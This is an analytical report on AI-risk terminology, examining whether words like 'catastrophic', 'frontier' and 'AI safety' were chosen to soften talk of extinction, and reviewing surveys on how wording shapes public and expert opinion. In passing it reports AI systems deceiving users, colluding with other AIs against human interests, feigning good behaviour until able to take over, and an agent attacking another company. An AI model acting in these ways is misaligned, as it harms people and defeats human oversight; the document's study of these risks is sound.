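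*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers choose a term to stand in for what worries them and the term stops matching that worry. For example, American export controls on powerful computers began with a threshold of 195 million operations per second. Although officials kept raising it, the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from America's rivals.

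From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria will probably favour definitions based on computing power over ones based on tests of capability. Only the legislature can amend the law, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold. The annual review doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators change them.

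## Whether the milder words were chosen to reduce alarm

A law or company policy can cover human extinction without using the word. Some people who fear extinction suspect that authors chose "catastrophic", "extreme" or "severe" because those words frighten fewer readers, and Soares thinks such authors lack courage.

This suspicion combines three claims: that authors chose a milder word than they could have, that they did so to reduce alarm, and that they thereby hid what they believed. Suppose a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone writes to a minister about "severe harm". If she uses the phrase because the minister's department does, she has chosen a milder word, but not to calm anyone. If she wants to keep the minister calm but explains on the next page that the harm could include extinction, she hasn't hidden her belief. And if she thinks extinction is very unlikely, "severe harm"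 may be exactly what she means.

### "AI safety" as a euphemism

The best evidence of deliberate softening concerns an older phrase, "AI safety". In the 2020 interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch said that people who cared about extinction had used it "as a euphemism for preventing human extinction risk". He explained that before 2018 "it was hard to talk about negative outcomes at all". He credited Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell with helping to make safety a normal subject in AI research. People worried about extinction could then discuss it as "AI safety" too.

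Critch wasn't sure that this had been a mistake, but by 2020 he thought it had become "a real problem". He had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", which makes sense only if "safety" has a specialized meaning. The word ordinarily covers accidents at a particular time and place, such as a crash, but he thought many of the ways to destroy humanity would play out over years. He wanted people to say "existential safety" when that was what they meant.

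His account directly supports the first claim and gives some support to the second, since these speakers avoided a subject that their listeners found hard to discuss. Whether they hid anything depends on the listener. Colleagues with the same fear knew what "AI safety" meant, just as nobody misunderstands "passed away", but an engineer who worked on car brakes would not have known. Even the blogger who wrote about the interview, who worked on these risks, admitted sometimes failing to distinguish ordinary safety from the existential kind.

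This is one man's recollection of unnamed colleagues, and it concerns a phrase used before "frontier AI" and other newer terms spread. The recollection makes it more plausible that later terms were chosen to sound milder, but doesn't show that they were. Critch himself moved towards plainer words. The paper he was discussing, written with David Krueger, had "Human Existential Safety" in its title, and in 2023 both men signed the statement on extinction.

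The organisers of that statement thought people were still reluctant to speak about the most severe risks, which their preamble described as "difficult to voice". An announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope of bringing existential risk "further into the overton window". Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

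But the same organisation also used milder words. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes the organisation's mission as reducing "societal-scale" risks, and a month later Hendrycks and two colleagues put "catastrophic" in the title of their overview. It is very unlikely that they were hiding a fear of extinction, because their organisation had just announced that fear to the press.

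### Choosing words for an audience

A 2023 guide to AI terms openly advised readers on how to choose words for different audiences. Its author wrote it for people who explain AI risk to non-specialists, particularly those trying to improve government policy, and wanted to help them avoid terms with "unnecessarily negative connotations".

The author expected "superintelligence" to sound weird or like science fiction to many people, and to divide AI ethics researchers because it so explicitly concerns future systems. "General-purpose AI" might sound less speculative than "AGI". The author's default was "advanced AI", which is neutral and free of jargon, although a speaker would have to explain how advanced. "Frontier" seemed popular in Washington, at least among Democrats. President Kennedy had called his programme the New Frontier, and politicians had more recently proposed an Endless Frontier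 Act. But one person associated the word with American colonialism, and using it might make a speaker seem sympathetic to the industry.

This is good evidence that someone in the field recommended words for their effect on listeners, but the aim may not have been to calm them. An official who hears "superintelligence" and thinks of a film about robots is more likely to laugh than to panic, so an adviser who says "advanced AI" instead may be trying to make the official worry more.

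The guide is also about names for machines, and it doesn't advise anyone to stop saying "extinction". Its author criticised one definition of "transformative AI" for concentrating on economic growth and seeming to play down other effects, "such as causing extinction", which suggests that the author wasn't trying to keep extinction out of the discussion.

In a few places the author considered how exciting or frightening a term might be. "Powerful AI" might sound more attractive or scarier than "advanced AI", and so might encourage people to race to build it, to demand protection from it, or both. Talk of "AGI" or "God-like AI" might also persuade more people that such a machine was worth building. Someone worried about this would choose a duller word to avoid tempting governments and companies, rather than to reassure the public.

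Three specialists who commented on a draft gave more ordinary reasons for their preferences. Garfinkel disliked "AGI" mostly because he didn't really know what it meant and because it had "some baggage". Another wanted phrases that make clear whether a system exists yet. The third pointed out that officials were becoming familiar with "foundation model" through the European Parliament's proposed changes to the AI Act. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had also come to regret the emphasis on "AGI", a term he called confusing because it stresses generality above everything else.

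The guide isn't evidence of why anyone first chose "frontier AI", because the term was already established when it was written. Its author cites both the paper by Anderljung and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum. The author guessed that the companies had picked the word for their forum partly for its pleasant associations with discovery.

A participant in an online discussion among people who work on AI risk came closer to admitting what the critics suspect. This person often preferred to talk about avoiding catastrophe because it seemed far more plausible to listeners and removed the need to win an argument about extinction. They acknowledged that listeners might not feel how large the risk was, but accepted less alarm in order to be believed.

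Another participant objected that "catastrophic" could describe a bank losing $500 million. The reply was that an AI unable to cause even that much damage probably couldn't end civilisation either, so work on the smaller danger would help with the larger one. Someone pointed out in a further comment that this reasoning may fail if a hostile AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. The person who preferred "catastrophe" accepted this but still thought the word pointed towards the right kind of work. People can evidently choose the milder word because they think it is useful, not only because it is soothing.

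### The charge against Anthropic

A commenter in the same discussion accused Anthropic of already using "catastrophic" to obfuscate. The commenter wrote that the company used the word exclusively on its website and in its papers, and never talked about extinction or disempowerment. The commenter later added that the company had used "existential" three times, but in oblique ways that barely counted.

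The current version of Anthropic's main safety policy, from July 2026, does not fit this description. It uses "catastrophic risk" as its main term but lists existential threats among the harms the term covers. The 2023 version gave a far smaller harm as its example, so the company now explains the word in graver terms. A critic could still object that "existential threats" is vaguer than "extinction", especially when politicians apply the phrase to inequality.

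The company's leaders have also signed a statement that uses the plainer word. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and four other co-founders: Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. They signed as officers of Anthropic, months before the company published the first version of its policy. Customers wouldn't learn much from signatures on another organization's website, but signing publicly suggests the leaders weren't trying to hide their belief.

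The charge as worded is too strong for Anthropic's 2026 documents, but the commenter may still have been right about the website when the comment appeared. A company can be frank in one place and evasive in another, so a fair test would count the words across its pages year by year.

The accusation about motive is harder to assess. "Catastrophic" suits a policy that covers biological weapons as well as loss of control, because the company would also want to prevent an attack that killed a million people, even though that is far short of extinction. But a company that wanted to sound less alarming to customers and investors would choose the same word. The legal definition in California's SB 53 can't explain the original choice, because Anthropic was using "catastrophic risk" two years before the bill became law.

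### Amodei's reasons for "powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei said he preferred "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he thought was imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype" (quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*). According to ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be*, he also wanted to avoid "grandiosity" because extravagant claims can put people off.

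That essay was mainly about the benefits of AI, so the plainer term was at least as likely to temper readers' hopes as their fears. ITPro also noted that Amodei and Sam Altman had both published essays about the future while their companies were seeking funding, though it acknowledged this could be a coincidence. Investors might well find "powerful AI" more credible than "AGI". If so, Amodei would have had a financial reason to use the term as well as a concern for accuracy, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more to him.

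In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, used "powerful AI" again, this time for the source of the dangers. He defines it as a machine that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work together. This comes close to what Bostrom called a superintelligence, but "powerful AI" is a milder name, and a reader who saw only the name could easily underestimate the machine.

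Amodei also wanted warnings about AI to be sober enough to outlast changes in political fashion. He complained that some of the least sensible people had dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thought they had demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, provoking a backlash that left the subject politically divided. By 2026 many politicians were interested only in the opportunities, although he considered the real danger much closer than before.

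He chose calmer language partly for its effect on readers, but he didn't want to leave them calm. He said the essay was an attempt to "jolt people awake". Axios reported that he thought governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. He compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses inside a data centre that he thought would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

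Amodei also said plainly that the result could be the end of humanity. In his examples, an AI might decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, or because it has concluded that it is in a video game where it must defeat all the other players. He called the combination of intelligence, independence and poor control "a recipe for existential danger".

Amodei uses milder language than Soares, perhaps partly because he is less pessimistic. He denied that anyone could show from first principles that AI systems would turn against people, or even that they probably would, and he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully. Soares expects disaster unless the companies stop, so he has a stronger reason to put the word "dies" on the cover of a book.

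### Authors who also signed the extinction statement

The signatures on the extinction statement offer a simple check for two of the papers that spread the newer words. Shevlane and colleagues published "Model evaluation for extreme risks" in May 2023, the same month as the statement, and Anderljung and colleagues published "Frontier AI Regulation" in July. If these researchers feared extinction but wanted to hide it, they would probably have avoided signing.

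| Paper | Authors | Found among the signatories | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model evaluation for extreme risks" | 21 | at least 10 | Bengio, Bolina, Christiano, Dafoe, Farquhar, Kim, Kokotajlo, Leung, Phuong, Whittlestone |
| "Frontier AI Regulation" | 24 | at least 8 | Brundage, Hadfield, Horvitz, Korinek, Leung, O'Keefe, Trager, Whittlestone |

Seven people, including Jade Leung and Jess Whittlestone, co-wrote both papers. The two papers have 38 different authors in total, and at least 16 of them, or about 42 per cent, signed. More may have signed, because the website doesn't display the whole list at once. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so these are unlikely to be pranks.

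The dates matter because people could have changed their minds between the two documents. An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023, the day after publication and about five weeks before the "frontier" paper appeared, included at least 14 of the 16 signatories who worked on the paper. Anton Korinek, Cullen O'Keefe, Leung and Whittlestone, four of the paper's six lead authors, are on the list. The paper credits all six with helping to set its direction, so the overlap includes people who shaped the paper, not just people who attended a workshop or commented on a draft.

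The overlap is strong evidence against the idea that these 16 people concealed their concern from the public, though a minister who read one of the papers and never saw the statement would not know what the paper's authors feared. The overlap also shows that they were willing to use the stronger word elsewhere, which fits the claim that they chose milder language for the papers, but it doesn't show why they did so. Someone might leave "extinction" out of a paper because it would scare officials, because the paper was about testing or regulation, or because a co-author objected.

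Authors who aren't among the 16 weren't necessarily sceptics. Some may have signed further down the list, and others may never have been invited or may have disliked the comparison with nuclear war. Signing committed people only to the view that reducing the risk should be a global priority, not to a particular probability. Authorship is also an imperfect guide to opinion, since Anderljung and colleagues warned that their paper's authors didn't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

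A figure like 42 percent would be more informative if compared with the signing rate among researchers who wrote about "existential risk" in 2023. If the two rates were the same, the choice of words would reveal little about what authors believed, but if the second were twice as high, the milder words might partly reflect milder opinions.

### "Extreme", "frontier" and "severe"

What the two papers discuss also makes concealment unlikely. Shevlane and colleagues never used the word "extinction", but they counted widespread human disempowerment as an extreme risk and wanted to test whether a model could be drawn into colluding with other AI systems "against human interests". An author who wanted to keep readers from imagining an AI takeover would have left out both points.

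Anderljung and colleagues named the evasion of human control as a danger. In a footnote, they added that it "seems rash to dismiss the possibility" of models that deceive their users, and that some researchers thought current training methods were likely to produce such models. They are frank about how the harm could arise, but "severe risks to public safety" is a mild description of what might result.

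The terms in both papers were also chosen for practical reasons. One term described a category of harm that could guide tests. Anderljung and colleagues chose "frontier AI" over "general-purpose AI", which European lawmakers were already using and which is no more frightening. The Cambridge researchers of 2021 had used the House of Lords committee's own phrase, "extreme risks". In the retitled Bengio paper, which the University of Oxford (2024) announced, the word "extreme" made the title stronger.

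The claim that people chose "extreme" and "frontier" to hide a belief is weak, and the claim that they wanted to reduce alarm is a guess. "Frontier" has pleasant associations, and some people plausibly like it for that reason, but it names a kind of AI and can be used in the same sentence as "extinction". *A Right to Warn* used both words. The reasons for choosing "catastrophic" were mixed. One person openly preferred it because it was easier to believe, while Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to include smaller harms that could grow into larger ones.

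The evidence that milder words were chosen to reduce alarm is strongest for "AI safety", where it rests on Critch's account, and for the avoidance of "superintelligence" and "AGI", where advisers and Amodei said they were thinking of the audience. Even in these cases, speakers usually worried that listeners would dismiss them, not that listeners would be too frightened.

"Severe" is the hardest to judge. It appears in company policies and in texts that many governments had to approve, where a weaker word may be the only one everyone will accept. A negotiator who believes AI could kill everyone might reluctantly agree to "severe", while one who finds that fear absurd might insist on it, and the published text would be the same either way. Drafts showing who removed a stronger word, and why, would be much better evidence.

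## Whether the wording changes what people believe and support

People who avoid the word "extinction" often expect listeners to dismiss it, while people who insist on it expect milder words to leave listeners unmoved. Experiments have shown that a warning about AI can change some people's views within an hour, but there is little evidence on whether it matters if the warning uses "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic". Nobody seems to have published a study that changes only that word and then measures what people believe about AI or which policies they support.

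### Experiments that change the words

A clean test would give randomly chosen groups the same questions with one term changed. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* reports such an experiment, which randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". The researchers recommended keeping the first two because the public may respond less to unfamiliar terms. "Crisis" and "emergency" sound more alarming, but their effect was evidently too small to justify a switch. "Existential risk" and "frontier AI" are probably unfamiliar to most people too, so this result could count against both.

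The nearest equivalent for "existential" comes from *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, a November 2024 forum post in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities reported three pilot surveys. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked various terms and ideas on a seven-point scale. Some saw only the terms, some only descriptions, and some both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" were both described, in identical words, as a field that tries to reduce threats to civilisation such as pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology. People who saw both terms and descriptions were shown this description under one of the two names, chosen at random, so only the name differed.

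Rethink Priorities singled out "global catastrophic risk reduction" as relatively well liked in all three forms. It did not say the same of "existential risk reduction", although people preferred that term to "longtermism", the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. "Existential security" did poorly as a bare term. These results suggest that "existential" may be the less appealing word, but the pilot could reliably detect only large differences. Each person also rated several items, which encouraged comparisons that a newspaper reader wouldn't make. Someone can also dislike the name "existential risk reduction" and still believe the risk is real.

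Most of the terms scored lower on their own than with a description, apparently because many people chose the neutral answer when they saw only the name. The choice of name may therefore matter less to a speaker who has time to explain "existential risk" than to someone writing a headline.

Another of the surveys used the word "extinction". About 1,400 Americans read short descriptions of eight causes, each in a milder or a more controversial version, and rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to the cause. The milder version for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The more controversial one described work to prevent threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the more controversial versions less, but the two AI descriptions differ in more than the word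 "extinction", since only the milder one includes research and regulation as a remedy.

For pandemics, a description that mentioned "the destruction of humanity" was as popular as a milder one. Rethink Priorities suggested that Covid-19 may have made such language seem less alarmist. If so, people might also react differently to "extinction" after a serious AI incident, and a test from 2024 could already be out of date.

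The surveys also give some reason to distrust confident advice about wording. Rethink Priorities opened prediction markets on six of its comparisons, and traders got four wrong. For example, traders expected British respondents to prefer "effective altruism", but the respondents preferred "global catastrophic risk reduction".

Another experiment tested the effect of describing AI as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans who had passed a reading test. Most had read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers tried to keep the substance the same. Participants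 answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works.

The humanlike wording changed their answers little or not at all. But a separate group of 97 read extracts from articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. The articles' claims evidently mattered more than whether models were described as "thinking". "Extinction" and "catastrophe" may differ from humanlike wording, because replacing one with the other changes the claim as well as the style. Hou and colleagues also note that language could have a gradual effect that would not show up in a single session.

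### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics of existential language often say that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

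Participants in each of three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks from AI, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

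The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading none. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | not used | not used | +0.31 |
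| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | not used | not used | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be significant (1 to 10) | not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the numbers in the last four rows is negative, but they would all be negative if existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, existential headlines lowered the rated significance of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger third study found a small difference in the other direction. In the first study, people who had read about existential risk became slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm.

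The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, but only by about a quarter of a point out of five. In the third study, every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

More oddly, people rated existential outcomes, such as human extinction, about as significant as immediate harms, such as misinformation. Parfit suspected that most people fail to see how much worse extinction is than other disasters. But a ten-point scale leaves little room to express the difference, since anyone who gives misinformation a nine can give extinction only one point more.

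These experiments are good evidence against the claim that warnings about existential risk make individual readers care less about present harms. They don't settle Richards and colleagues' argument about parliaments' limited time, because a reader can give every danger a high rating without having to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and points out that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remains an open question. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

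### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they compared the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed both surveys.

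They asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. That is close to Bostrom's broad meaning of "existential". The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A third of the audience raised their estimates, 7 per cent lowered them, and the rest did not change theirs.

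Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

The event tested the effect of the arguments, not the wording, because both surveys used the same question. People changed their minds in the hour between the surveys, when they heard Soares's reasons and Kestin's objections. To learn whether the word "extinction" helped, the organisers would have needed a second, randomly chosen audience to hear the same case with a milder word, but the event had no comparison group of any kind. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker helped write the study.

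Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the 22-word statement on extinction released in 2023. Other pollsters had used the same sentence, and the results varied widely.

| Who answered | Date | Agreed with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |
| American adults, polled by Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 59% |
| American voters, polled by YouGov | July 2023 | 70% |
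| Harvard audience before the event | March 2026 | 93% |
| Harvard audience after the event | March 2026 | 96% |

Two national polls on the same sentence, taken about a month apart, differed by 11 percentage points, perhaps because the pollsters chose their samples differently or offered different answers. Comparing a poll that used "extinction" with another that used "catastrophe" would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of the word. Measuring it requires a single experiment that randomly assigns respondents to one wording or the other.

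### What moves voters

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered American voters and 120 experts who had published at leading AI conferences. Each person judged 18 scenarios, from biased software to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did, with regression coefficients of 0.31 for likelihood and 0.65 for impact. Both groups thought existential scenarios less likely than the others but worse if they happened. Voters were also more in favour of slowing AI down. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts to get those 120, so the expert sample may not represent the field.

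Support for a policy can also persist when the wording changes. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimated that 51 per cent of American adults would support a temporary pause on some AI research, and found more support than opposition however the question was framed.

But people who agree with a warning when a pollster reads it to them may not have had the danger in mind beforehand. When Rethink Priorities asked British adults in 2024 to name likely causes of human extinction, only 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons. Campaigners who use the word "extinction" may first have to explain how AI could cause it.

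In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigners should lead with everyday harms. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least persuasive of four messages, so a typical participant saw every message about three times.

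Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. A message's theme mattered more than its style.

This is useful evidence for anyone who wants signatures on a petition, but the method only ranks messages against each other. One of the six themes had to come last, even if all of them would have persuaded people. A message about losing a job also differs from one about extinction in its subject, its timescale and the solution it suggests, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the word "existential". The paper's title contrasts "catastrophic" with "concrete", and its advice is as much a reason to avoid vague talk of catastrophe as talk of extinction. Weapons of mass destruction, a more tangible way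 for many people to die, scored better than existential risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues also drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). It found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. The paper reports that roughly 60 per cent of people in various polls also worry about losing control of AI. Voters therefore seem about as worried about loss of control as about jobs and relationships, but they act on some of these worries more readily than others.

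The researchers offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these theories apply to AI. They also cite Google data showing that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but from a very low base, and that the Bletchley summit barely affected them. In August 2025, news about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot produced a far larger rise in searches for "AI suicide."

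They hope that public anger about such cases will lead to independent audits, testing before release and liability rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that campaigns might instead lead to parental controls for chatbots. A group can also lose trust if it hides its main concern, as critics accused ControlAI of doing over deepfakes. A campaigner can avoid this by starting with jobs or children and then saying plainly that extinction is a concern too.

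### What moves AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 AI experts rated statements about the dangers of AI. About 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". These figures add up to about 121 per cent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

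These answers are consistent, since a danger can be both real and exaggerated, but they mean the 78 per cent can't be read as the share of experts who expect a disaster. The word "catastrophic" adds to the uncertainty, because someone thinking of a failed power grid and someone thinking of human extinction could both agree with the statement. The survey didn't test a version with "existential", so it can't show whether the milder word won more agreement.

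Field also gave each participant one of four readings at random: the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the problem of controlling AI, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Participants found Russell's summary the most convincing.

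About 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that machines with different goals would seek some of the same means, or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about such ideas. About a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to do so. Still, someone addressing researchers would probably gain more by explaining how AI could cause the harm, and how large a harm they mean, than by changing the adjective.

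### Legislators and the events of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and warnings that AI could cause human extinction drew wide public attention. More American lawmakers then called for regulation. The episode can't show that the word "extinction" led to those calls, though people who favour plain speaking could reasonably find it encouraging.

The word "extinction" wasn't new, since the heads of leading companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023. By September 2026 the speakers and the news had changed. Listeners who dismiss a chief executive's warnings as corporate strategy may take a researcher who resigns more seriously, because resigning means giving up a job. The resignation also came after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agent had attacked another company, and after the employees' open letter. The leaders' joint appeal that September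 made strong demands without using the word "extinction".

An experiment could separate these influences by showing readers versions of one short warning that vary the word ("extinction", "catastrophe" or "severe harm"), the speaker (a company employee, a professor or a campaigner) and whether the text mentions the July attack. With 500 readers for each of the 18 versions, the study would need 9,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Each word would have 3,000 readers, enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points in support for a law.

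Legislators might not respond as voters did, because they have parties, donors and government positions to consider. The best evidence about legislators comes from ControlAI's meetings in Britain, where the word "extinction" didn't put off every politician. But ControlAI had no comparison group that received a milder statement, and the dispute over SB 1047 remains unsettled for much the same reason.

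A campaign group could make such a comparison by randomly choosing which of two statements to show each politician. With 160 meetings, 80 for each statement, the group could probably distinguish a gap from chance only if it was about 20 percentage points or more. A smaller effect could still matter in a close vote, but detecting it would take several times as many meetings.
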